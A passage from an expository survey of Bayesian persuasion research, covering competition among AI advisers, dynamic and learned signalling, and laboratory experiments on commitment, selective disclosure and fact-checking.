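Collina and colleagues also relax the requirement that an aligned system could show the person exactly which action is best. If it can only give her estimates, a tiny difference between two systems' estimates could change which action she takes. They therefore have her report her estimates honestly throughout and choose more or less at random among actions that look nearly equal. Under a further condition on how her evidence overlaps with the systems', she still gets close to the best possible payoff. With ten actions and a 5 percent chance of failure, the formula behind this guarantee requires about 600 trillion rounds of conversation to bring the bound on her estimation error down to 0.1, though far fewer may be enough in practice.

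The 2ε guarantee holds without these extra conditions if the person evaluates all the systems in advance and then uses only the one that serves her best. If her payoff fell short by more than 2ε, any provider could get her to choose its system by switching to the aligned rule, and at least one would want to. *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) studies a similar choice of one sender and also finds that competition can force full information. Its argument assumes that senders are unsure of one another's preferences and that each has some chance of being fully aligned with the receiver.

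### How plausible the assumption is

To test whether a weighted average of AI systems can be closer to a person's judgments than any single system, Collina and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rephrase a prompt in 100 ways and treated each version as a separate system. The systems rated 1,000 moral scenarios, and GPT-4.1-mini with the original prompt stood in for the person. The best weighted average had about 52 percent less mean squared error than the best single system. When the systems rated films and the target was the average rating by real viewers, the reduction was about 71 percent. A third test compared nine language models with individual respondents to public opinion surveys. The best combination with non-negative weights again beat the best single model.

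These results support the idea but don't measure ε. The theorem requires a bound on the largest error over all actions and states, and that error can be large even when the average is low. In the moral scenarios, the "person" and all 100 systems were also the same model with differently worded instructions, which probably made the "person" easier to approximate than a real one.

Collina and colleagues also computed equilibria for small games with up to six systems, in which the person picks one system and gets one message. Their theorem already implies that her payoff can't fall below the bound. In the computed equilibria, it sometimes equalled the bound but was usually higher, and in most cases it rose considerably when a second system joined the first.

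The assumption fails when the systems share a bias. Suppose each of the doctor's systems gets an extra payoff of 0.2 whenever she prescribes any drug. Every weighted average of their payoffs then contains the same 0.2, so ε is 0.1 however many of these systems she consults. The theorem therefore only limits her loss to 0.2, and no provider has a reason to tell her when a patient would be slightly better off without treatment.

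Collina and colleagues show that if each system's payoff equals the person's on average, with independent random errors, a large enough group of systems will satisfy the assumption. For ten actions, ten states and an ε of 0.05, their formula gives about 1,660 systems for 95 percent confidence. But only a few companies build leading models, and they train them on much the same text with similar methods, so the models' errors are unlikely to be independent. The film ratings suggest the same, because the simple average of the 100 systems did worse than the best single one, whereas independent errors around the right answer would mostly have cancelled out.

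The proof also relies on all the systems having the same evidence, since any one of them must be able to show the person her best action. If each sponsor's unpublished trial results were available only to its own system, the providers would be like the two drug companies that could test only their own products. A rival that wanted to expose a bad drug would have no evidence to show the doctor.

Providers must also keep to their conversation rules and find an equilibrium, and the hardness results make it doubtful that they can find one in complex cases. Collina and colleagues concede both points and suggest that cheap talk may be the better model for AI agents that adapt over time. With only one provider there is no competition, and Yachbes and Tardos derive limits on what the person can gain in that case.

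## Persuasion over time and by agents that learn

The receivers discussed so far mostly act once, on a message from a sender who knows their prior and payoffs. When a receiver acts repeatedly, the sender also chooses when to reveal information. A sender or receiver who initially lacks relevant knowledge can learn from earlier rounds.

### News released over time

*Beeps* (Ely, 2017) studies a sender who privately watches a changing state and sends messages to a receiver who always acts on her current belief. In the main example, a manager controls the email alert on an employee's computer and wants her to keep working. Emails arrive at random, on average one an hour, and she stops to check once she thinks the chance of one waiting is above 0.5.

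| Alert | Average time worked before she checks |
|---|---|
| Never beeps | 42 minutes |
| Beeps at once for every email | 60 minutes |
| Beeps at once for 80 percent of emails | 70 minutes |
| Beeps for every email, 42 minutes late | 102 minutes |

With no alert, the chance that an email has arrived within t hours is 1 − e^(−t), which reaches 0.5 after 42 minutes. An immediate alert keeps her working until the first email arrives, which takes 60 minutes on average. Random beeps keep her working longer on average because she sometimes continues after an email has arrived, and because silence is still fairly good evidence that none has.

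The delayed beep does best. After the first 42 minutes, as long as she hears no beep, she knows that no email is more than 42 minutes old. The chance that one has arrived in the last 42 minutes is exactly 0.5, so she keeps working until the beep.

No other alert can do better than the delayed beep. She works only when the chance that no email has arrived is at least 0.5, so the probability that she is working at time t is at most twice the probability that no email has arrived by then, or 2e^(−t). The delayed beep reaches this limit at every moment after the first 42 minutes. A similar argument limits the prosecutor to 60 convictions.

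Ely solves such problems in general by applying the concave closure in every period. Let f(μ) be the belief that μ will drift to by the next period if the receiver hears nothing, and let δ be the weight the sender puts on the future. The value V of a belief to him then satisfies

V = cav[(1 − δ)v̂ + δV(f(μ))]

where cav is the concave closure and v̂ is his payoff in the current period. In the email problem, the manager sends nothing while her belief is below the threshold. Once it would rise above the threshold, he splits it between the threshold and certainty.

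This schedule needs commitment, because the manager would rather stay silent when the time comes to beep. *Keeping the Listener Engaged* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2023) drops commitment in a model where information takes time and is costly to both sides. Persuasion can then fail completely. But as the costs shrink towards zero, the equilibria include outcomes ranging from close to the sender's best signal under commitment to close to full revelation.

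A firm that wants people to check their phones more often has the opposite aim from Ely's manager. Iyer and Zhong (2021), in *Pushing Notifications as Dynamic Information Design*, find conditions under which a firm can increase checking by adding phantom notifications or muting some real ones, even though consumers understand what it is doing.

A receiver who plans ahead, unlike Ely's employee, has more reason to wait if the sender promises her information later. *Persuading the Principal to Wait* studies this effect, for example when a firm wants its regulator to delay intervening. The judge, who is right 70 percent of the time without evidence, would rather wait for complete evidence as long as the delay lowers her payoff by less than 0.3.

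Whether to release information gradually or all at once can also depend on the sender's attitude to risk. In a model by Chen and Liu (2026), a principal influences when an agent stops experimenting and trades off the average stopping time against its riskiness. The principal's coefficient of risk aversion determines which form of disclosure is best. The sender may also be learning the state himself. Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2024), in *Persuading while Learning*, study an impatient sender who wants a product adopted and is still gathering evidence about it. Under a condition on how his evidence accumulates, his best plan in each period is to trigger adoption if his belief falls within a certain interval.

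### A sender who doesn't know the receiver

Now suppose the prosecutor faces a new judge in each case and doesn't know how strict she is. Lenient judges convict when the probability of guilt is at least 0.5, and strict judges when it is at least 0.9. His usual investigation leads to convictions in 60% of cases before lenient judges and none before strict ones. A more accurate investigation, designed for strict judges, leads to convictions in a third of cases before either type. If 700 of 1,000 judges turn out to be lenient, the first investigation would have led to 420 convictions and the second to 333.

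A sender's *regret* compares what he earned with what the best single signal would have earned against the same receivers:

R = max over π of Σ v(π, kₜ) − Σ v(πₜ, kₜ)

Here kₜ is the receiver's type in round t, πₜ is the signal the sender used, and v is the sender's expected payoff. A prosecutor who always ran the more accurate investigation has a regret of 87. A learning method has *no regret* if its average regret per round goes to zero as the number of rounds T grows.

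In *Online Bayesian Persuasion* (2020), Castiglioni, Celli and colleagues studied this problem in the hardest case, where an adversary picks the sequence of types in advance from a finite list. The sender can choose among infinitely many signals, and his payoff jumps whenever a small change in the signal changes the receiver's action. Castiglioni and colleagues show that he can restrict himself to a finite set of signals, built from the corners of the regions of beliefs in which every type's best action stays the same. For the two kinds of judge, the corners are 0, 0.5, 0.9 and 1, and he needs only the three signals that pair 0 with one of the others. He can then use any standard method for choosing among finitely many options. If he learns each receiver's type after she acts, his total regret grows only as √T.

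The prosecutor often sees only what the judge did. He then learns nothing about the judge's type from the more accurate investigation, because both kinds of judge convict after "guilty" and acquit after "innocent". To find out how many judges are lenient, he has to risk using the weaker evidence. An algorithm by Castiglioni and colleagues reserves some randomly chosen rounds for such experiments, and its total regret grows as T^(4/5).

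Bernasconi, Celli and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Rates and Efficient Algorithms for Online Bayesian Persuasion*, cut this to the best possible rate, √T, up to logarithmic factors. They describe each signal by its payoff against each type, so the sender has to learn only one number per type, however many signals he has.

The rate leaves out a large constant. With two types, a million rounds and payoffs between 0 and 1, the bound on total regret is about 1,400 if the sender sees the types and about 168,000 if he sees only his payoffs. The second bound would allow a loss of about 17 convictions per 100 cases, but it is a worst-case guarantee and actual losses may be much smaller.

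Computing time is a bigger obstacle. Castiglioni and colleagues prove that even if the sender knows how common each type is, it is NP-hard to guarantee a payoff within α of the best one, for any α below 1. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so this rules out almost any useful guarantee. It also means that no polynomial-time method can bring average regret to zero over time unless NP problems have fast randomized algorithms, which few computer scientists expect. The difficulty comes from the number of states, and if that is fixed, as in the courtroom example, the sender can learn in polynomial time.

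The sender can also avoid the difficulty by asking receivers to reveal their types. *Bayesian Persuasion Meets Mechanism Design* (2022) lets him offer a menu of signals, from which each receiver picks the one she likes best. A single signal for everyone has to recommend an action for each type, so with ten types and three actions there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible messages. A menu needs only three messages for each type, or 30 in all, but it must ensure that no type prefers another's signal. A lenient judge, for example, would otherwise pick the more accurate investigation over the one that the prosecutor intended for her. Bernasconi and colleagues use menus to get √T regret in polynomial time.

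Uncertainty about types makes persuading a group harder too. When the sender knows the receivers' types and each receiver decides separately, he can easily compute the best private signal if his payoff is supermodular or depends only on how many of them act. *Multi-Receiver Online Bayesian Persuasion* (2021) proves that, for these payoffs, no-regret methods cannot run in polynomial time when types are unknown, under the same assumption about randomized algorithms. Bernasconi and colleagues show that menus make polynomial-time no-regret methods possible here as well, if each receiver has two actions.

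### A sender who doesn't know the prior

Zu, Iyer and Xu (2021), in *Learning to Persuade on the Fly*, consider a sender who knows the receivers' payoffs but not how common each state is. In their example, a platform recommends videos from a new channel. It sees each video's quality before recommending it, but only gradually learns how often the channel makes good ones.

The obvious method, estimating the prior from past cases and using the signal that is best for the estimate, is risky because that signal leaves the receiver indifferent, so a small error can change the receiver's action. Suppose the prosecutor estimates that 30 percent of defendants are guilty when the true share is 29 percent. If he uses the investigation that is best for 30 percent, a judge who knows the true share has a belief of 0.488 after "guilty", just below the 0.5 needed to convict, and acquits everyone.

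Zu and colleagues instead keep a set of plausible priors around the estimate and use the best signal that is obedient under every prior in the set. Such a signal always exists, since full disclosure is obedient under any prior. After 1,000 cases with 300 guilty defendants, the prosecutor might consider any prior from 0.27 to 0.33 plausible. To persuade a judge with a prior of 0.27, he can report at most 37 percent of innocent defendants as guilty, compared with 43 percent for a prior of 0.3. If the true prior is 0.3, he wins 55.9 convictions per 100 cases instead of 60.

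This caution lowers his chance of a conviction in each case by about 1.4 times the margin around his estimate. The central step in Zu and colleagues' proof shows that, in general, the loss is at most proportional to the margin. The margin can shrink roughly as 1/√t after t cases, so the total loss over T cases grows roughly as √T. In the courtroom, with a margin of exactly 1/√t and accurate estimates throughout, he would lose about 280 convictions in 10,000 cases, out of a possible 6,000. Their program runs in polynomial time and guarantees a total loss of order √(T log T). They also prove that no method can do better than order √T, even one allowed to make some recommendations that receivers would reject.

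The result requires every action to be best for the receiver over a region of beliefs with some width. If an action is best only along a line, the sender can't reliably recommend it without knowing the prior exactly. Zu and colleagues give such an example, where a method whose recommendations stay obedient under nearby priors loses a constant amount in every round.

If the sender knows neither the prior nor the receiver's payoffs, he has to search for the beliefs at which she changes her action. *Online Bayesian Persuasion Without a Clue* (2024) proves that his regret can then be exponential in the number of states, because the best signal may depend on an action that the receiver takes at only one belief.

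| What the sender doesn't know | Best known growth of total regret, ignoring logarithms | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver's type, which he sees afterwards | √T | Computing time |
| Receiver's type, when he sees only her action | √T | Computing time and a larger constant |
| Prior | √T | No action can be best only on a thin set of beliefs |
| Prior and receiver's payoffs | √T | Can be exponential in the number of states |

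### Signals that change what happens next

In these learning problems, one round doesn't affect the next. Wu, Zhang and colleagues dropped that assumption in *Sequential Information Design* (2022), which introduced the *Markov persuasion process*, in which a sender faces a stream of receivers who each care only about their own round. Each receiver's action helps determine the situation that the sender and the next receiver will face.

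Suppose that each day a platform offers a different driver a trip to an outlying district. The trip suits her with probability 0.3, and she goes if she thinks that probability is at least 0.5. The platform knows whether the trip suits her and gets a payoff of 1 whenever she goes. If it cares only about today, it uses the prosecutor's strategy and recommends every suitable trip and 3/7 of the unsuitable ones, so a driver goes on 60 percent of days.

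Now suppose that after an unsuitable trip, no driver will go to the district for four days. The platform's signal then causes an average of 1.2 lost days for every day on which a driver is willing to go, so the platform gets 0.6/2.2, or about 0.27 trips a day. It would get 0.3 by recommending only suitable trips, so it does better by being honest, even though none of the drivers can punish it. If drivers stayed away for only three days, the misleading signal would still be better for the platform, at about 0.32 trips a day.

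A sender who knows how the process works can solve his problem backwards from the last round. In each situation he chooses the recommendations that maximise his payoff today plus the value of the situations they lead to, provided today's receiver is willing to follow them. Wu and colleagues give a method for a sender who must learn the priors, his payoffs and how situations change. It assigns optimistic values to situations that have rarely occurred, so that the sender explores them. It uses only signals that would persuade receivers under every plausible prior, as Zu and colleagues do. Its regret also grows as √T.

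### Receivers who learn

A receiver who doesn't know the sender's signal can still keep a record of how each action turned out after each message and choose accordingly. Tao Lin and Yiling Chen analysed such receivers in *Persuading a Learning Agent* (2024), where the sender can't commit.

If the receiver's learning method has no regret for each message, the sender can get arbitrarily close to his commitment payoff. He uses the same signal every time, and she learns what his messages mean. His evidence has to be slightly stronger than it would be under commitment, because she learns slowly when she is nearly indifferent. If she loses at least δ from each mistake and her total regret over T rounds is R, she makes at most R/δ mistakes. His total loss is then roughly δT from the stronger evidence plus R/δ from her mistakes, which is smallest when δ is √(R/T). This makes his average loss of order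 √(R/T), the same order as Lin and Chen's bound.

Some learners let him do better than commitment. Consider a regulator who approves drugs by averaging all her past experience with each message. As in the earlier drug example, she grants full approval if at least 80 percent of past drugs with that message were safe and restricted approval from 50 percent. With a prior of 0.6 and restricted approval worth 0.7 to the firm, its commitment payoff is 0.8 per drug. It can use three messages, A, B and C, as follows:

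| Drugs | Message A | Message B | Message C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 60 safe, 15 unsafe: full approval | None | 25 unsafe: rejected |
| Next 180 | 45 unsafe: restricted approval | 108 safe, 27 unsafe: full approval | None |

In the second phase, every drug with message A is unsafe, but she keeps granting restricted approval because of the good record from the first phase, until the total reaches 60 safe and 60 unsafe. The firm averages 0.8625 per drug. It can then use up the good record of message B and build another under a new message. With enough repetitions, its average approaches 0.925.

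The regulator has no ordinary regret in this example. For message A, her total payoff is zero, and no single action used throughout would have done better. But she would have gained 45 by rejecting the drug instead of granting restricted approval each time. *Swap regret* measures this kind of loss. It is the most she could have gained by replacing each action she took with a fixed alternative every time she took it.

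Lin and Chen prove that a sender can't get significantly more than his commitment payoff from a receiver with no swap regret. We can treat each pair of a message and the action she took as one message of a single large signal. No swap regret means that each action was close to the best one for the cases in which she took it. The large signal is therefore nearly obedient, and a sender with commitment could have used it himself. With only two actions, no ordinary regret implies no swap regret, so the prosecutor can't exploit a learning judge in this way.

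### Training artificial agents to signal

When both sides are artificial agents in training, neither begins with a known strategy. Yue Lin and colleagues studied this case in *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023). In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. *Policy gradient*, the most direct method, shifts probability towards actions that led to higher rewards.

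A sender's messages in this setting affect its reward only through what the receiver does, so its update has to account for how the receiver's behaviour depends on the message. Lin and colleagues call the resulting update the *signalling gradient*. A receiver who gets misleading messages also learns to ignore them, so Lin and colleagues add the obedience conditions to the sender's training objective as constraints. The sender then gets less credit for a signal that a self-interested receiver wouldn't follow.

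Lin and colleagues test their method on a standard problem about recommendation letters, which has the same structure as the courtroom example. A third of a professor's students are strong, and the professor wants every student hired. Honest letters get a third of them hired, and the best signal gets two-thirds. They also test it on a grid game in which the two agents want the receiver to reach different targets, and they report that it works well on such tasks. These games are small, and linear programming solves the recommendation problem exactly, so the results mainly show that training can find persuasive signals without being given the receiver's best response.

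Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion as a Bargaining Game*, note that finding the sender's best long-run strategy against receivers who plan ahead is NP-hard. Earlier researchers proposed strategies in which the sender threatens to stop informing a receiver who disobeys, or promises her better information later. Lin and colleagues treat these strategies as bargaining moves and argue that most of the sender's power comes from making the first offer, an advantage that disappears in a long relationship unless something enforces it.

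In the courtroom example, the judge can refuse to listen and acquit everyone, which would give the prosecutor 0 and make the judge right 70 percent of the time. John Nash's bargaining solution picks the agreement that maximises the product of both sides' gains over refusal. If the prosecutor wins a share x of cases, between 0.3 and 0.6, the prosecutor's gain is x and the judge's is 0.6 − x. The product is largest at x = 0.3, where the prosecutor discloses everything.

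Lin and colleagues tested their bargaining account by asking language models to solve the persuasion games. They first gave several models problems with known answers. Two models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, passed, and their solutions to the persuasion games agreed with the account. This is weak evidence, because the models' training text probably included the standard results on bargaining, and a model can reproduce a familiar answer without working out the game.

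## Laboratory evidence on senders and receivers

Economists test these models by paying students to play the sender and the receiver. Until recently, most of these experiments didn't let the sender commit to a strategy in advance. In their review of this work, Fréchette and colleagues report that senders who can lie usually reveal more than theory predicts, and that receivers trust them too much. Senders who can only withhold evidence usually reveal less than theory predicts, partly because receivers aren't suspicious enough when senders withhold it.

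Some of this contrast comes from the predictions themselves. Senders can err only by revealing too much when theory predicts no disclosure, and only by revealing too little when it predicts full disclosure. Bayesian persuasion predicts partial disclosure, so senders can err in either direction.

### An experiment that varies commitment

Fréchette and colleagues recruited 384 undergraduates at New York University. In their game, the computer draws a ball from an urn that holds one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver guesses the colour and gets $2 if she is right. The sender gets $2 whenever she guesses red. This is the courtroom example with a prior of 1/3 instead of 0.3. Each round has three stages:

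1. The sender chooses a signal. He moves sliders to set how often each colour of ball leads to the message "red", the message "blue" or a blank message.
2. The sender sees the ball and can change his plan for that colour.
3. The receiver sees the original signal but not the change. She says what she would guess after each possible message.

The computer drew the message from the sender's original signal with a fixed probability, and otherwise from the changed plan. This probability, the sender's degree of commitment, was 20, 80 or 100 percent. At 100 percent, there was no second stage in which to change the plan. In three of the six treatments, senders could lie. In the other three, the software blocked the message "red" for a blue ball and "blue" for a red one, so senders could only withhold information. Each student played one role in one treatment for 25 rounds, with changing partners,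 and saw the full outcome after each round. The analysis uses the last ten rounds.

Fréchette and colleagues measure information by the correlation between the ball's colour and the receiver's guess. The correlation is 1 if she always guesses right and 0 if her guesses are unrelated to the colour. With full commitment, the sender's best strategy is to send the signal "red" for every red ball and half of the blue ones. If the receiver follows the signal, the correlation is 0.5. Real receivers make mistakes, so the researchers mostly replaced their guesses with those of an ideal Bayesian receiver, which makes the measure depend only on the senders' choices.

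The measure drops abruptly near the receiver's threshold. A sender who calls half of the blue balls red scores 0.5, but one who calls 55 percent of them red scores 0, because the posterior probability of a red ball after the message "red" is about 0.48 and an ideal receiver always guesses blue.

### What senders did with commitment

The 80 percent treatments give the most direct test, since the same sender acts both before and after seeing the ball. Where senders could lie, the correlation was 0.43 for their original plans and 0.02 for their revised ones. They had planned to report many blue balls truthfully, but once they saw a blue ball they tended to call it red. Where senders could withhold the color but not lie, the correlation rose from 0.83 to 0.99. They had planned to send no message for some red balls, but when a red ball came up they showed it.

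Theory predicts both changes. Because they go in opposite directions, simple explanations such as carelessness or a general taste for honesty can't account for them. The figures for the changed plans are partly estimated, because each sender revised his plan only for the colour he saw. His choices for the other colour were estimated from the average in the same session.

The table gives the correlation for the two stages combined, averaged over senders.

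| Commitment | Senders can lie: predicted | Observed | Senders can only withhold: predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

As the model predicts, greater commitment led senders to reveal more information when they could lie and less when they could only withhold it, but both effects were smaller than predicted. When senders could only withhold information, raising commitment from 20 to 100 percent lowered the correlation by 0.13, about a quarter of the predicted fall.

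The most surprising result is in the bottom row. In theory, a ban on lying makes no difference when the sender has full commitment, but the correlation was 0.77 with the ban and 0.34 without it. Using the receivers' actual guesses, the correlations were 0.68 and 0.22, so the ban helped receivers a great deal.

It is less clear that senders who could lie revealed too little. Fréchette and colleagues also calculated how much higher an ideal receiver's average posterior for red is when the ball is red than when it is blue. This measure has no abrupt drop. Its predicted value under full commitment is 0.25 for both rules, but the observed value was 0.30 where senders could lie and 0.69 where they could only withhold. By this measure, senders who could lie revealed slightly too much. The gap between the rules remains, but most of it comes from senders who could have hidden good news and didn't.

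Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego's *Supplement to “Rules and Commitment in Communication”* (2022) reports a further treatment in which the receiver is harder to persuade. She gets only 67 cents for correctly guessing red, so she should guess red only if she thinks its probability is at least 3/4. The best signal then identifies five in six blue balls as blue, instead of one in two. The stricter receiver did get better evidence, but the difference in posteriors rose only from 0.30 to 0.42, about a third of the predicted rise from 0.25 to 0.63.

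### Commitment blindness

Fréchette and colleagues trace much of the gap between the two rules to senders who behave as if they had no commitment, which they call *commitment blindness*. When such a sender can lie, he announces that he will always send the message "red", so the receiver learns nothing. When he can only withhold, he shows every red ball and hides every blue one, so she can always infer the color. The same mistake therefore lowers the correlation when senders can lie and raises it when they can only withhold.

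To look for such senders, the researchers used a standard algorithm that sorts the strategies in each of the 80 percent treatments into four groups:

| Group | Senders can lie | Senders can only withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the predicted strategy | 46% | 23% |
| Commitment-blind | 30% | 33% |
| Mildly averse to lying or hiding | 9% | 22% |
| Responds to commitment but reveals too much at first | – | 22% |
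| Noise | 15% | – |

These are shares of strategies, not of people, but a typical sender stayed in the same group more than 80 percent of the time. Aversion to lying can't explain the pattern by itself, because it would lead senders who can lie to convey more information. In the treatment that allowed lying, 30 percent of the strategies conveyed almost nothing.

We can't tell from the experiment why some senders behave this way. Fréchette and colleagues suggest that these senders may not understand commitment, may have wrong beliefs about receivers, or may copy their second-stage plan into the first stage. The first stage is also harder because it requires a plan for both colours. But the task was about equally hard in the treatment with the stricter receiver, and senders there still responded in the right direction.

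Fréchette and colleagues also fitted a statistical model in which both players make random mistakes, but less often when a mistake would lower their payoff more. It reproduces 70 to 80 percent of the gap under full commitment. The support for the model is weaker than that figure suggests, because its senders choose among typical strategies taken from the same data, separately for each rule.

### How receivers used the messages

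Receivers understood that a sender's announced signal matters only if it binds the sender. When senders could lie and had full commitment, receivers were about 40 percentage points more likely to guess red if the announced signal implied a posterior probability of red above one half than if it implied one below. With 20 percent commitment, the difference was only 6 points. When senders could withhold information but not lie, the differences after a blank message were 56 points with full commitment and 14 points with 20 percent commitment.

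But receivers fell well short of Bayes' rule. In an experiment reported in the supplement, 70 more students played a version of the full-commitment game with only two messages, "red" and "blue". Receivers guessed red only 57 percent of the time when the posterior for red was above one half, and 11 percent of the time when it was below. They also responded to the word itself. When the posterior was at least one half, they guessed red after 62 percent of "red" messages and 38 percent of "blue" messages. A few guessed blue even when the message made it almost certain that the ball was red.

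Individual receivers were more consistent than they appear in the averages. Nearly nine in ten made more than 80 percent of their guesses as if following a personal threshold, guessing red when the posterior was above it. The thresholds varied widely. Only a quarter of receivers were within five percentage points of the threshold that the same method would assign to a Bayesian. Some of the others demanded much stronger evidence, and some accepted much weaker.

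Because receivers vary in this way, a signal that leaves a Bayesian receiver indifferent will not persuade those who want a little more proof. Fréchette and colleagues estimate that the most profitable signal against these receivers would have had a correlation of 0.60 where senders could lie and 0.75 where they could only withhold. A correlation of 0.60 means calling about 37 percent of blue balls red, instead of half. The sender still gains by hiding some information, as the model's central idea holds. However, the receivers' mistakes account for only about a third of the gap between the two rules, and they should have made senders who could lie *more* informative than theory predicts.

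Receivers' mistakes also made the sender's payoff less sensitive to his signal than it would be with Bayesian receivers. A sender who chose a poor signal therefore lost less money and had less reason to learn.

### Choosing which evidence to show

In Fréchette and colleagues' experiment, a sender who could only withhold information had one fact to show or hide. A newspaper or a drug company usually has many facts and room for only a few. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) studied senders in that position who could not commit in advance to what they would disclose and could not fabricate facts. The 414 subjects were students at Columbia University and New York University.

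In their game, an urn is red or yellow with equal chances. Its balls carry the letters A to D:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red urn | 45% | 25% | 20% | 10% |
| Yellow urn | 10% | 20% | 25% | 45% |

The sender sees the colour of an urn and the letters on several balls drawn from it. He can show the receiver at most one ball in some treatments and at most three in others. The number drawn is either that maximum, 10 or 50, and the receiver knows which. She then states the probability that the urn is red. The sender earns more the higher the probability she states, and she does best by stating what she believes. Students played 30 rounds, and the analysis covers the last 15.

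In the equilibrium that Farina and colleagues focus on, the sender shows his best balls. How strongly they suggest a red urn depends on how many balls he drew. If the receiver sees three As and the sender drew only three balls, the probability that the urn is red is about 0.99. If the sender drew 50, the probability is only about 0.53, because a yellow urn would also have given him at least three As about 89 percent of the time.

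Senders mostly chose this way. When they drew no more balls than they could show, they showed only about two-thirds of them, so concealment was common. When they drew 10 or 50, they showed between 95 and 100 percent of the number allowed and relied on selection instead. Farina and colleagues measured how favourable the evidence was by scoring each ball from 4 for an A to 1 for a D, counting a missing ball as a D. Senders who could show one ball averaged 2.31 with one draw and 3.63 with ten. Over half of all senders followed the predicted strategy in at least 80 percent of the rounds.

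The next table again measures information by the correlation between the state and the receiver's answer. One column uses the answers of an ideal receiver who knows how senders in the treatment behave, and another uses receivers' actual answers.

| Balls shown | Balls drawn | Predicted | Ideal receiver | Actual receivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
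| 1 | 50 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 50 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.15 |

Letting a sender choose from more draws doesn't always make his evidence less informative. A sender who draws ten balls and can show three can usually find good ones even in a yellow urn. But if he shows a C, he must have drawn fewer than three balls marked A or B, which is strong evidence that the urn is yellow. With 50 draws he almost never has to show a C, and the evidence becomes nearly worthless.

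Senders revealed far more than predicted when they had 50 balls. Farina and colleagues attribute this to a minority whom they call *deception-averse*. These senders show their best balls when the urn is red, but not when it is yellow, when they often show their worst. They could not have lied, since the evidence was real, but they avoided misleading the receiver with true facts. They made up 17 percent of senders in the treatment with three balls shown out of 50. An ideal receiver facing only them would have reached a correlation of 0.90, compared with 0.48 for the majority who followed the predicted strategy. The deception-averse senders earned less as a result, averaging 51 points out of 100 per round, compared with 65 for the majority.

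Receivers grew more sceptical as the number of draws rose, but by less than the senders' behaviour justified. After a single A, the average answer was 0.82 when the sender had drawn one ball and 0.64 when he had drawn 50. For messages with the same grade, receivers lowered their answers by 64 to 80 percent of the justified amount. Their answers were too high on average in every treatment, by 5 to 12 points on a 100-point scale.

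Receivers made few mistakes with evidence that no one had selected. Where the sender could show one ball, they were about 10 points too optimistic when he showed nothing, and 10 to 12 points too optimistic when he showed the best of many. Selection caused more error overall because it happened in nearly every round with 10 or 50 draws, while concealment happened in about a third of cases even where it was most common. Farina and colleagues can reproduce these patterns with a model in which some naive receivers take whatever they see at face value.

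A disclosure rule that forces senders to show as many balls as they are allowed does almost nothing when they have many to choose from, because they already do so. In simulations by Farina and colleagues, the rule has little benefit even when the sender draws one ball and can show it. The correlation stays at 0.32, or rises to 0.34 if receivers also read the compulsory evidence better. The rule stops manipulative senders from hiding bad news, but it also stops deception-averse senders from hiding misleading good news.

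Farina and colleagues are more optimistic about requiring senders to show more, such as two letters of recommendation instead of one. They write that this always helps the receiver, in both their theory and their experiment. The experiment does show a benefit with 10 draws, where the correlation rose from 0.26 to 0.62. With 50 draws, actual receivers did slightly worse with three balls than with one (0.15 compared with 0.23), a difference that isn't statistically significant but gives no evidence of a benefit.

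### Fact-checking

In practice, a sender often faces an outside check, such as a witness who contradicts the prosecutor. Min and Ederer (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection*, analyse a sender whose false messages are flagged with probability q. The receiver trusts unflagged messages more, so the sender can lie more often. As long as q is small, he lies just enough to cancel the benefit of the checks, and both players' payoffs stay the same.

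In a conference poster, *Bayesian Persuasion with Fact-Checking*, Samad and Rentschler tested persuasion with fact-checking on 240 students at Utah State University. They used an urn with one red and two blue balls, and senders had full commitment. The chance that a lie was flagged was 0, 25, 50 or 75 percent, depending on the group. Each group had 60 students and played 20 paid rounds.

In theory, a receiver will guess red after an unflagged "red" if unflagged lies about blue balls are no more common than red balls. The sender can therefore lie about up to half of this urn's blue balls without checks, two-thirds with checks at 25 percent, and all of them with checks at 50 percent. If he lies that often, the receiver guesses red two-thirds of the time in each case.

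When the checking rate is 75 percent, the sender can no longer offset the checks by lying more, and the receiver should gain. In theory, the sender's best signal is then to call more than half of the *red* balls blue. A flag on that lie proves that the ball is red, and the lies that escape a flag make the message "blue" persuasive. Even so, the receiver guesses red only 53 percent of the time. Samad and Rentschler's summary of the theory, that checking won't help because senders lie more, therefore holds for three of their four groups.

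Senders' rate of lying didn't change noticeably as checking increased. Receivers were more likely to guess a colour when its posterior probability was higher, so the checks helped them. If senders keep lying about half of the blue balls, a 50 percent chance of a check raises an ideal receiver's accuracy from 67 to 83 percent.

Samad and Rentschler think the senders may dislike lying, may lack the sophistication to see the opportunity, or may not expect receivers to follow Bayes' rule. Senders may also expect the truth to be more persuasive, as Gneezy and Serra-Garcia (2025) suggest in *Truth Is (Wrongly) Believed To Be More Persuasive*. In their experiments, senders recorded true and false video messages about news events and wrongly expected the true ones to be more believable. Most of those asked to persuade told the truth even when they had a financial incentive to lie. Commitment blindness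 could also contribute, since a sender who already says "red" every time has no more blue balls to lie about.

I put less weight on this result than on the others. The poster gives its findings mainly as graphs and short statements, and the lack of a change in lying is convincing only if the experiment could have detected one.

### Simpler tasks and competing senders

Designing a signal with sliders is hard, and some of the mistakes may come from the interface. Fréchette and colleagues describe three experiments that made the task easier. Nguyen (2017) let senders choose from a short list of ready-made signals. A large share of senders chose optimally given how receivers behaved, and they revealed part of the truth. Au and Li (2018) had senders choose the posteriors directly, so that receivers didn't need to apply Bayes' rule. Their model adds reciprocity, and some of their results conflict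 with the standard theory. Aristidou and colleagues (2019) compared persuasion through information with persuasion through payments. Senders gained more at the receiver's expense with information than with payments. Their average strategy was close to the predicted one, partly because the design built some of the predicted behaviour into the task.

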